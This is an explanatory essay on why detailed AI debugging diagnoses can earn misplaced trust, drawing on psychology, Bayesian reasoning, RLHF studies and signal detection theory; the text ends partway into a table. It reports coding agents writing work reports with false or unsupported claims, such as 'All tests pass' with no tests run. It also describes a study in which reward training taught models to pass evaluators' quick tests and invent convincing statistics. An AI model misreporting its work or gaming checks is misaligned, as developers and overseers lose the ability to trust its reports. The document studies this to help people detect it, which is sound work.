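# Explanation detail and misplaced trust in AI debugging help

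## What does an AI assistant claim when it explains a bug?

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. Programmers now give much of this work to AI assistants built on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and code and generate more of both. A programmer describes a fault, and the assistant returns a diagnosis of its cause, often with a repair. Some diagnoses are one sentence long, while others run to several paragraphs and name files, line numbers, settings, earlier code changes and test results.

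Readers can take specific details in an explanation as a sign that the assistant investigated the bug, and sometimes it did. But a language model can also put a line number copied from an error message next to a mechanism that nothing in the code confirms, and state both in the same tone. The reader sees only the finished text. Studying this problem requires separating four questions that people often conflate: whether the diagnosis is true, whether the assistant observed anything that supports it, whether the reader believes it, and what the reader then does.

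### Chat assistants, agents and work reports

An assistant can check only what it has access to. A simple chat assistant works from whatever the programmer pastes into the conversation, perhaps one function and an error message. It cannot open the other files or run the program again, so anything it says about them is inference. An agent can do both. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that use tools, run commands, observe the results and plan further actions, unlike "copilots", which complete lines of code and answer questions in a chat window. In the paper's experiment, 20 students worked with both kinds of tool. With the agent, they got about 35% more of the work right and spent about half the time, largely because the agent could debug and set up software on its own. But programmers who use an agent often read about the results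 afterwards instead of running the suggested code and seeing what happens, as they would with a chat assistant.

Developers often use coding agents for debugging. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents recorded. About 12% of the developers' requests were for debugging, and another 18% were for help understanding existing code. Shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs and handle files, made up more than 45% of the agents' actions.

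When an agent finishes, it writes a work report describing what it did, found and tested. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the session logs in an earlier release of the same collection. The median session contained 59 actions, the median report contained four claims, and on average a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some shortening is unavoidable, but the wording of a report doesn't show which claims are backed by an action. One report included the sentence "All tests pass," but the log for that session showed only file reading and text searches through the test files, with no tests run.

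Many developers nonetheless read the report instead of the record. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents work. Afterwards they skimmed summaries and spot-checked, though at least one read every line. Several treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One described deferring to the model about unfamiliar libraries: "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Twelve of the 17 worked for one company and most delegated small tasks, so their habits may not be typical of other developers.

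### A constructed example: the missing region

In this invented example, a company runs a job every night that totals its sales by region. The program keeps a table of regional settings in a cache, a copy in memory that it reloads from a configuration file at intervals. One night the job crashes with a missing-key error for "eu-west", which means the program looked up that name in the table and found no entry. The true cause is that the company opened the region the day before and nobody added it to the configuration file.

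The developer pastes the error message into a chat assistant, which answers that the region is probably missing from the configuration. The developer also gives the problem to an agent with access to the code. After several minutes it returns this:

> The job crashes at line 84 of `regional_totals.py`. A recent change cut the cache lifetime from 300 to 30 seconds. When the lifetime runs out, a background thread empties the cache before refilling it, and the nightly job read the cache in that gap. The crash comes from this race between the two threads. I added a lock to stop them from using the cache at the same time, and all 41 tests pass.

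A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in a program, and a race is a fault that appears only when threads happen to run in a certain order. The one-sentence answer is right here. The long diagnosis wrongly blames a race, though the explanation is plausible because races do cause crashes like this one. The diagnosis makes six claims, and the basis for each is very different.

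| Claim | What the agent did | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The crash happens at line 84 | Read the line number in the error trace, the list of steps the program was in when it stopped | Yes |
| The cache lifetime went from 300 to 30 seconds | Read the new value in the file, beside a comment giving the old one | Yes |
| A thread empties the cache before refilling it | Inferred this from the name of a function, without opening the function | Yes, as it happens |
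| The job read the cache in that gap | Nothing: no log or run shows it | No |
| The race caused the crash | Nothing: no test tried to reproduce it | No |
| All 41 tests pass | Ran the tests after adding the lock | Yes, but no test covers the race |

A careful developer might well check some of these claims and find that line 84 contains the lookup, the file gives a lifetime of 30 seconds, and the 41 tests pass on a second run. After three successful checks the diagnosis looks correct, but none of them tests whether the two threads ever collided.

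The developer could check the cause in other ways, such as searching the configuration file for "eu-west" or running the job several more times. A race should make the crash come and go, whereas a missing entry should stop every run that includes a sale from the new region. To use an observation as evidence for one cause over another, someone has to work out what each cause predicts, and this may be hard for current systems. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) traces where AI agents go wrong when they investigate scientific systems. The agents interpreted single pieces of evidence reliably, and they found the decisive observation in a full record once someone told them what each competing cause predicted, but they could not derive those predictions themselves.

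The same work found that agents could restore a system's behaviour without identifying what had gone wrong. This could easily happen with the nightly job. If the agent had also changed the program to skip any region without settings, the next run would finish, but the totals would silently omit sales from eu-west. The developer would then have a false diagnosis and a fix that appeared to work.

Splitting a diagnosis into parts makes such gaps visible. *JustDiag!* (2026), a method for diagnosing faults in running systems, separates evidence (direct observations) from findings derived from that evidence and from statements that still need verification. The line number and the cache lifetime are evidence under this scheme, the emptying of the cache is at best a finding, and the collision and its role in the crash are statements that still need verification. The passing tests are also evidence,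 but not of the collision or its role in the crash.

Real reports contain the same mixture. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports. They also describe separate cases, some of which resemble the invented one. In one, an audio program played no sound, and the agent reported that a particular component was producing a stream without audio. An earlier assessment had only suggested this as a possibility, and none of the agent's observations singled out that component. The replacement code then built successfully, but this showed only that it compiled, not why the old code was silent. In another case, an agent repaired a plugin that hung at startup. The rebuilt plugin passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a stand-in for the program the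 plugin belonged to. The agent assured the user that startup would no longer hang, but it did when the user tried it.

### Accuracy, grounding and faithfulness

A claim or diagnosis is accurate if it is true, and grounded if something the assistant actually read, ran or observed supports it. A claim is checked if it is backed by an observation of the same object, in the same version and under the same conditions, so a test with a stand-in program does not check a claim about the real one.

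The chat assistant's answer about eu-west is correct but ungrounded. It is a lucky guess, though a plausible one, since a missing-key error often means a missing entry. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, measured how often agents that diagnose database faults make such guesses. They planted known faults, recorded which objects each agent opened, and scored the answer separately from the investigation. In one case, a daily revenue figure reads $124 million instead of $127 million because an upstream table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents correctly name the exchange-rate table. One inspected the rates and the payments and traced the links between them. The other read only the revenue figure and a build log, which covered a third of the relevant evidence.

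Kwok and colleagues count a correct answer as a lucky guess when the agent has inspected less than half of the accepted trail of evidence. Seven commercial models found the right cause 48% of the time on average, and an average of 18% of each model's correct answers were lucky guesses. All the lucky guesses came from cases with an explicit error, and none were among the 105 correct answers in cases where the data was wrong but no error appeared. Error text can reveal the cause, as the name "eu-west" does in the nightly job. The measure is somewhat rough because it recognises only one trail per fault. In 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent could take a shortest route to the cause and still have its correct answer counted as a lucky guess.

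An assistant can also name the correct cause of a bug without having verified it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a set of test cases for agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, includes an investigation in which the agent correctly identified both the faulty component and the root cause. The cause was a mismatch between a label and the selector meant to match it, but the agent never compared the two. A correct guess is enough to restore the service, but an assistant that skips this check would not catch its mistake on a later fault where the error message is misleading.

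Faithfulness is a separate matter again. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they set it against plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose an agent opens the configuration file, finds no entry for eu-west and cites the file as its reason. The diagnosis is accurate and grounded. If the model had in fact settled on the answer from the error message alone, before any file was open, the explanation would still be unfaithful. The developer repairing the job has little reason to care, because the file settles the question however the model got there. Someone trying to predict how the model will handle a different bug has more reason to. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation,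 and that when they try, they end up measuring plausibility. (Yang and colleagues use "unfaithful" differently, for claims that are false or that the agent's records do not support. Those are failures of accuracy or grounding.)

### Trust, reliance and detail

Trust is a reader's belief that the assistant or its answer is right, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance is what the reader does, such as accepting the answer or merging the fix into the shared code. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that experiments often confuse the two. They compare two studies that set out to measure trust, one by counting how often people followed a machine's prediction and the other by giving people a questionnaire. These methods can produce different results. In an older experiment they cite, people rated some automated aids as more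 trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

A developer fixing the nightly job may doubt the assistant's explanation of the race condition and still merge the lock at two in the morning, because the totals are due at eight. Another may fully believe the explanation but wait for a colleague's review. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticize some studies in their own field for using the rate at which programmers accept generated code as a measure of trust. Time pressure and the nature of the task also affect acceptance. Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, reviewed 88 papers and surveyed 25 practitioners, and likewise found that researchers define trust in coding models loosely and measure it inconsistently. A finding about "trust" is therefore hard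 to interpret without knowing whether the participants gave a rating or made a decision.

Drawing on philosophy, Baltes and colleagues also point out that a person can have good reasons for trust, such as reports of strong performance, and still trust too much because the reports overstate that performance. The developer who confirms line 84, the cache lifetime and the 41 tests in the work report is in roughly this position. The developer has good reason to believe in the race, but the agent's account of it goes further than what the agent observed.

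Detail combines length and specificity, which is how exactly an explanation names things such as files, lines, values and mechanisms. The agent's diagnosis has more of both than the chat assistant's, but they can vary separately. "`regions.yaml` has no entry for eu-west" is short and very specific, while three paragraphs on how configuration data can sometimes be unavailable when a program needs it would be long and hardly specific. When a claim names a file, the reader can open that file and refute the claim in seconds if it is wrong. This helps only with the claims the reader actually checks, and in the nightly job, opening a file can't test the decisive claim that the two threads collided.

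The two diagnoses of the crash differ in both accuracy and detail, so a developer's preference for one would not show the effect of detail alone. A fairer comparison would give two groups of developers the same wrong cause and vary only the detail. One group would read that a race probably caused the crash, and the other would read the same claim with the line number, the two cache lifetimes and the 41 passing tests. This would test whether developers trust an equally wrong diagnosis more when it includes more detail.

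## Why is detail a better sign of checking in people than in language models?

A developer who tells a colleague that a crash starts at line 84 has usually looked at line 84. Looking takes a few minutes, inventing a line number risks embarrassment, and people who haven't investigated a bug tend to give vaguer answers. Readers therefore have some reason to treat detail from a person as a sign of checking. But a language model can generate a line number in a fraction of a second, whether or not it has opened the file, so detail is a much weaker sign of checking in its answers.

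Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how detail persuades people, mostly using short stories, court testimony and explanations of human behaviour. Detail often persuaded people even when it added nothing useful, though the effect varied a lot between settings and sometimes did not appear.

### Stories that seem likelier with more detail

Two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either is on its own. Statisticians call this the conjunction rule and write it as P(A and B) ≤ P(B). For example, "a race caused the crash after someone shortened the cache lifetime" can't be more likely than "a race caused the crash", because every case that fits the longer statement also fits the shorter one.

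People often judge a statement more likely when it includes more detail, even though added detail can't make it more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed this in a long series of experiments in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In the best known, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer breaks the conjunction rule, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people judging probability by how well a statement fits the description, and feminism fits Linda's.

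Another of their experiments is closer to debugging, because the added detail was a reason for the event. Participants read about Mr. P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation, and ranked several possible conclusions of the investigation. One group's list included the statement that he had killed one of his employees, and the other group's list added a motive, "to prevent him from talking to the police". In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% in the group given the motive, even though he could have killed the employee for another reason. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind immediately. The shortened cache lifetime in the nightly job arguably meets all three conditions.

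The added detail also has to connect with the rest of the story. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of participants thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question made the man over 55 an unrelated person, the error rate fell to 29%, even though the statement was just as long and specific.

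Expertise only partly protected people from this error. When practising physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms, they broke the conjunction rule 91% of the time on average. At a 1982 forecasting congress, where most participants were professional analysts, one group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to such a break together with a Russian invasion of Poland. Training in statistics helped more. Of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error in a version of the Linda problem where they rated each statement.

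The forecasters and the people who read about Mr. P. each saw only one version, like a developer who receives a single diagnosis and has no plainer one to compare it with. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of design with 1,032 online participants to repeat a 2001 experiment that grew out of the debate over Linda. One group estimated that, on average, 10 of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, while another estimated that 19 are both bank tellers and feminists. The effect did not appear for a second character, an artist's son named James, for whom the average estimates were 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans who are also artists.

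Circumstances also affect how often people make this error. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports experiments in which participants made it less often when they received small payments for correct answers, and much less often when they could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three. A developer reading a diagnosis alone has neither the payment nor the discussion.

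Researchers also dispute whether the answer is always a mistake. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) object to treating the conjunction rule as the whole of sound reasoning, because the rule ignores what the statements are about. This objection has some force for diagnoses. A developer who hears a detailed account of a bug from a colleague also learns that the colleague was able to supply the details. That can be a good reason to believe the account, depending on how the colleague came by them.

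### Trivial details and irrelevant science

Jurors seem to reason about witnesses in this way. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes the experiments he and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. College students read a summary of a criminal case with two eyewitnesses. One identified the defendant as the culprit, and the other, testifying for the defence, said it was someone else. In some versions, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items", while in others the witness recalled a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi.

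The snacks had no bearing on who committed the crime. Yet when the prosecution witness admitted she couldn't remember the items, 47% of students who read the vague version voted to convict, compared with 6% of those who read the detailed one. When nobody asked her about the items, the detail had no statistically significant effect. Bell's explanation is that the students used the detail to compare the two witnesses' memories. They credited the detailed witness with a better memory for the culprit's face, which made the rest of the testimony more believable.

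Even among people, that inference can be wrong. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which witnesses who identified the culprit correctly had worse memories for peripheral details. A witness has only one chance to look, and may miss the face while noticing such details. A programmer can go back to the code, so detail is a better sign of checking in a colleague's diagnosis than in testimony. In four later studies, Bell and another co-author found no significant effect of minor details on judgements of honesty, so the effect on jurors is not dependable either.

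Detail that has nothing to do with a scientific explanation's logic can make the explanation seem better. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues described 18 psychological findings to people and asked them to rate an explanation of each. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Some explanations of both kinds also mentioned the brain in a way that added nothing. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge other people's knowledge, and the version with neuroscience added that brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) recount in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* that the added neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22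 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested the effects of neuroscience content and length separately. The 322 participants found explanations more satisfying when they were longer and when they included neuroscience, and each factor had its own effect. Length therefore affected how satisfying people found human-written explanations a decade before Steyvers and colleagues varied it in explanations from language models.

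This effect has held up fairly well in replication, but Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, describe it as typically small or moderate and note that it doesn't change how much people objectively understand. Their analysis pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found stronger effects on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convincing they found the material. In an online replication by Väth and colleagues, with 430 participants, the irrelevant sentence raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Their classroom exercise contradicted the original finding. On a scale from −2 to 2, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated a good explanation 0.83 on average without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it.

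The best-known experiment on empty reasons measured what people did, not what they believed. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask to go ahead of people at a copying machine. For a small job, adding "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as giving a real reason, even though everyone at the machine has to make copies. For a bigger job, it worked no better than giving no reason. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites the experiment as evidence that people prefer longer explanations, but letting a stranger copy five pages doesn't require believing anything. The difference between small and large requests is more relevant to debugging, because it suggests that people examine a reason more carefully when accepting it inconveniences them more.

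### When the inference is sound

Detail should raise a reader's confidence only if right diagnoses are detailed more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a 70% chance of being right becomes odds of 70 to 30:

> odds after seeing the detail = odds before × (share of right diagnoses that are detailed ÷ share of wrong diagnoses that are detailed)

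The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the detail gives no information about whether the diagnosis is right, and higher ratios mean it gives more.

Suppose a developer's colleagues are right about 70% of bugs, and give detail in 60% of their right diagnoses and 20% of their wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so detail raises the odds that a diagnosis is right from 70:30 to 210:30, which is a probability of 87.5%. If an assistant is also right 70% of the time but gives detail in 95% of right cases and 90% of wrong ones, the ratio is only about 1.06, and detail raises the probability from 70% to about 71%. The table applies these invented numbers to 1,000 diagnoses from each source.

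| | Colleagues | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right and detailed | 420 | 665 |
| Wrong and detailed | 60 | 270 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.06 |
| Chance that a detailed diagnosis is right | 87.5% | 71% |

A developer who judges the assistant's detailed diagnoses as they would a colleague's will be 87.5% sure that each one is right. They will expect 12 or 13 in 100 of these diagnoses to be wrong, but about 29 will be.

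If the assistant were more accurate, this mistake would do less harm, but detail would be no more informative. Suppose the assistant were right 90% of the time and as likely to give detail as before. A detailed diagnosis would then have a 90.5% chance of being right, while a reader using the colleagues' ratio would be 96% sure of it. Readers' confidence should come mostly from the assistant's record on similar bugs, and hardly at all from how a particular answer looks.

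In this example, a vague answer from either the colleagues or the assistant lowers the probability of being right from 70% to about 54%, because both are vague twice as often when they are wrong. But the colleagues give vague answers 52% of the time and the assistant only 6.5%, so a developer gets a warning of uncertainty far more often from the colleagues.

The same formula applies to checking if "checked" replaces "right" and "unchecked" replaces "wrong". The kind of detail then matters a lot. Anyone can copy a line number from an error message the developer has pasted, so it's poor evidence of checking, even from a colleague. An unusual value from a file the developer never mentioned is much better evidence, provided the value is correct.

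Detail from a careful colleague can make the central cause more credible while making it less likely that every part of the account is true, which is consistent with the conjunction rule. If a diagnosis contains six independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is about 74%.

### Why models give detail either way

A language model builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from those likely to follow the text so far. It learned from text that includes many bug reports and forum answers naming files, versions and line numbers, so its diagnoses tend to include them too. These details can come from the relevant file if the assistant has read it, but the model can also produce details that fit the context without reading the file. A person who hasn't looked at the file has to make an effort to invent such details, whereas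 the model generates both kinds in the same way and with about the same amount of computation.

Long answers were normal in earlier chat assistants. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, analysed 82,845 conversations in which ChatGPT wrote code. These came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a free public website between April 2023 and May 2024. In the median conversation, ChatGPT wrote 14 times as many tokens as the user. Its replies averaged about 2,000 characters, compared with 836 for a typical answer on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

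The 14-to-1 ratio makes the difference look larger than it sometimes was. Users' messages averaged 971 characters, about half the length of a reply, probably because some users pasted in a lot of code while many others typed a single line. The replies include code as well as explanation, and the conversations cover all kinds of programming. Zhong and colleagues didn't compare the length of right and wrong answers, so their figures show that detail was common but aren't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

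A confident tone can also make an answer look checked. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers to programming questions conveyed risk less than human answers did, and many contained phrases such as "this will certainly fix it".

Longer replies aren't necessarily more useful. *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025) compared helpful and unhelpful ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared while working on problems in their projects. ChatGPT's replies contained significantly more code snippets in the helpful conversations, but no other structural or linguistic feature of the replies differed significantly. Developers can run a snippet, which they can't do with a longer explanation.

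### Training on human ratings

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers or choose the better of two, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. This teaches it to follow instructions and answer politely, but it also rewards anything else that raters like, including features that make a wrong answer look right.

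Length is one such feature. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, review earlier evidence that people working under time limits approve flawed answers that are wordy or assertive. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a language model with a reward model based on users' votes on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. The language model's answers became long and their quality fell.

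Developers have tried to correct for length by taking points off for each extra word, training the reward model on pairs of answers of similar length, and adjusting published rankings of models for answer length. These methods reduce the reward for padding but do little about specificity, because a one-line diagnosis can still name a file that the assistant never opened.

### What happened when a model learned to pass quick checks

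Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. Their main programming experiment used difficult algorithm problems, each with a description and an average of 34 tests that a correct program must pass. They first taught DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small code model, to imitate reference solutions. They then trained it further with rewards and compared the programs it wrote before and after the reward training.

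The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward agreed with human judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

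The evaluators were ten computer science and electronic engineering students with experience in Python. They had ten minutes to decide whether each Python program was correct, and they could write their own tests and run the code. They didn't know whether a program came from before or after the reward training. They earned up to $9 for a correct judgement, so they had a reason to be careful.

The reward training barely changed how often the programs were correct, but the share that evaluators approved rose by 14 percentage points. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31% to 46%. For a fair comparison of false acceptances, the researchers used only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted 30% of the wrong programs written before training and 48% of those written after.

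The evaluators worked at least as hard on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from after it could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the later program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier one, yet it passed every test the evaluator tried. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

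The programming experiment shows that when a model's reward resembles the checks people make, passing those checks can become a much weaker sign that the program is right. Wrong programs began to pass simple tests more often, while the share of right programs hardly changed. A developer who reruns the 41 tests in the nightly job is relying on this kind of check. The experiment involved no written explanations, so it isn't direct evidence about detail.

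The other half of the study did include explanations. In it, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could read the passage, along with an answer and a supporting argument from Llama-2-7B, a small model. Wen and colleagues trained this model with two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 65% with the first and from 47% to 70% with the second. Again, the share of correct answers hardly changed.

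This was partly because the invented evidence became more convincing. One question was about the effects of moving funds towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Before the reward training, the model argued for the wrong answer in general terms. Afterwards, it included what looked like quotations, with named researchers, dates and sums such as $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator accepted the answer and commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The arguments had also become more consistent, so detail was only one of several changes that could have misled people.

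The models in this study are small and old, and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current assistants. Wen and colleagues also found that models rewarded for correct answers instead of human approval gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

Developers can use such rewards for code because a computer can run the tests. But a reward for passing tests doesn't depend on whether the agent explained the bug correctly, so an agent can earn the full reward for a working repair and still name the wrong cause. The work reports that Yang and colleagues examined show that newer agents still have this problem, but they don't show how much of it comes from training on human ratings.

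### When specificity helps the reader

Specific diagnoses are still easier to disprove, because a developer can look up what they name. If an assistant gave only vague answers, its mistakes would be harder to catch and its correct answers would be less useful.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one wrong program from before the reward training put its main logic in a short, separate function, where evaluators could easily find the error. Another contained a line that read past the end of a list, and people spotted it quickly. The later programs had fewer features that made errors easy to find. In both cases the evaluators were checking the code itself, and they did better when its logic was easy to see.

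The likelihood ratio also applies to the results of checks. In the nightly job, confirming the details about line 84 or the cache lifetimes gives a ratio of about 1, because a developer would find the same thing whether the cause was a race condition or a missing entry. Searching the configuration file for "eu-west" is far more informative, but nothing in the agent's detailed diagnosis would lead a developer to do it.

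Detail can therefore steer a reader towards the claims that are easiest to confirm. *Burdensome Details*, an online essay about elaborate predictions, recommends asking where each detail came from. In the nightly job, that question would lead the developer to the collision between the two threads. The whole diagnosis depends on that one detail, and the agent had no source for it.

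## How can the effect of detail be separated from the effect of accuracy?

An assistant that has found the faulty line has more to write about, so its long, specific diagnoses may be right more often than its short ones. Developers may have noticed this, so if they trust the detailed diagnoses more, that alone doesn't show that detail misleads them. To isolate the effect of detail, researchers have to vary only the detail. They also have to report trust in right and wrong diagnoses separately, because extra trust is useful when a diagnosis is right and harmful when it is wrong, but raises the average rating in both cases.

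### Acceptance, discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Psychologists use it to study perception, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* does for people who miss objects in plain view. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who check AI output for errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used it to analyse how people take advice from AI. For diagnoses of bugs, it starts from two rates:

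- H is the acceptance rate for right answers, the share of right diagnoses that readers accept.
- F is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong diagnoses that readers accept.

In this theory, each diagnosis leaves the reader with an impression of how convincing it is. Right diagnoses are more convincing on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reader accepts any diagnosis above some threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. Nobody can observe the impressions directly, but H and F are enough to estimate both:

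> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0, while z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. A reader who accepts right and wrong diagnoses equally often has a d′ of 0, and one who accepts 84% of right ones and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of 2. A negative c means a tendency to accept, and a positive c a tendency to reject. (Some researchers count catching an error as the "hit". This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.)

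The table shows invented results for an experiment in which half the diagnoses are wrong.

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted (H) | 70% | 79% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted (F) | 50% | 61% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Bias (c) | −0.26 | −0.54 |
| All diagnoses judged correctly | 60% | 59% |

Readers of the long explanations accept more diagnoses, both right and wrong, and are no better at telling them apart. This is what we would expect if detail is a misleading signal that accompanies right and wrong diagnoses alike. If the long explanations had helped readers find errors, they would have accepted fewer wrong diagnoses, and F would have fallen. With H at 79% and F at 41%, for example, d′ would be about 1.03.

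Subtracting F from H is simpler, but it gives 20 points for the short explanations and 18 for the long ones, which looks like a slight loss of discrimination. Moving the threshold changes percentages by different amounts in different parts of the bell curve, and d′ corrects for this. The correction assumes that right and wrong diagnoses vary equally in how convincing they are. If they don't, a change of threshold alone can alter d′. Researchers can test the assumption by asking readers for confidence ratings, which show how they would perform at several thresholds.

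Separating these measures has changed conclusions in research on misinformation. Some experiments appeared to show that Bad News, an online game, helped people recognise fake news. *Re-examining the bad news game* reanalysed the data and found that, in all but two cases, the game had made players more inclined to call any news false, but no better at telling true from false.

A shift towards acceptance can make readers' judgements more accurate overall when most diagnoses are right. If the assistant in the invented experiment were right 90% of the time and H and F stayed the same, readers would judge 68% of diagnoses correctly with short explanations and 75% with long ones. But they would also accept 61 of every 100 wrong diagnoses with long explanations, compared with 50 with short ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold for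 rejecting a diagnosis, which depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. With nine right diagnoses for every wrong one and equally bad mistakes, a reader should reject a diagnosis only if the evidence is at least nine times as likely when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right. If accepting a wrong diagnosis is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, this ratio falls to one.

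H and F also depend on which judgments researchers count. Berger and colleagues counted only cases where people initially disagreed with the AI. Across ten datasets, mostly on medical images, online reviews and misinformation, people adopted 34% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people leaned towards rejecting advice. In 16 further conditions where the AI also gave explanations, they found no clear overall change in discrimination or bias. A developer who asks about a bug often has no diagnosis yet and may have no earlier opinion to defend, so the false acceptance rate could be much higher.

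### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated reader is 80% sure of each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 of them will be right. The developer in the earlier example was 87.5% sure of diagnoses that were right 71% of the time, and so was overconfident by about 16 percentage points.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measure calibration and discrimination separately in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. To measure calibration, they group answers by people's confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The result, called expected calibration error, doesn't show whether people were overconfident or underconfident. To measure discrimination, they use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right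 answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Under the bell-curve assumption, a d′ of 0.52 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64.

A reader can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. A developer who gives every diagnosis 70% confidence, from an assistant that is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. Another who is 60% sure of every right diagnosis and 55% sure of every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. If readers had trusted the assistant too little, longer explanations could improve their calibration without helping any of them find an error.

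### An experiment that would isolate detail

The best materials would be real bugs that developers have already fixed, each with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The fix and test don't settle every question about the cause, but they are much stronger evidence than researchers' own opinion of the code. For each bug, researchers would prepare right and wrong diagnoses and vary the features below independently.

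| Contrast | What stays the same | What the contrast measures |
|---|---|---|
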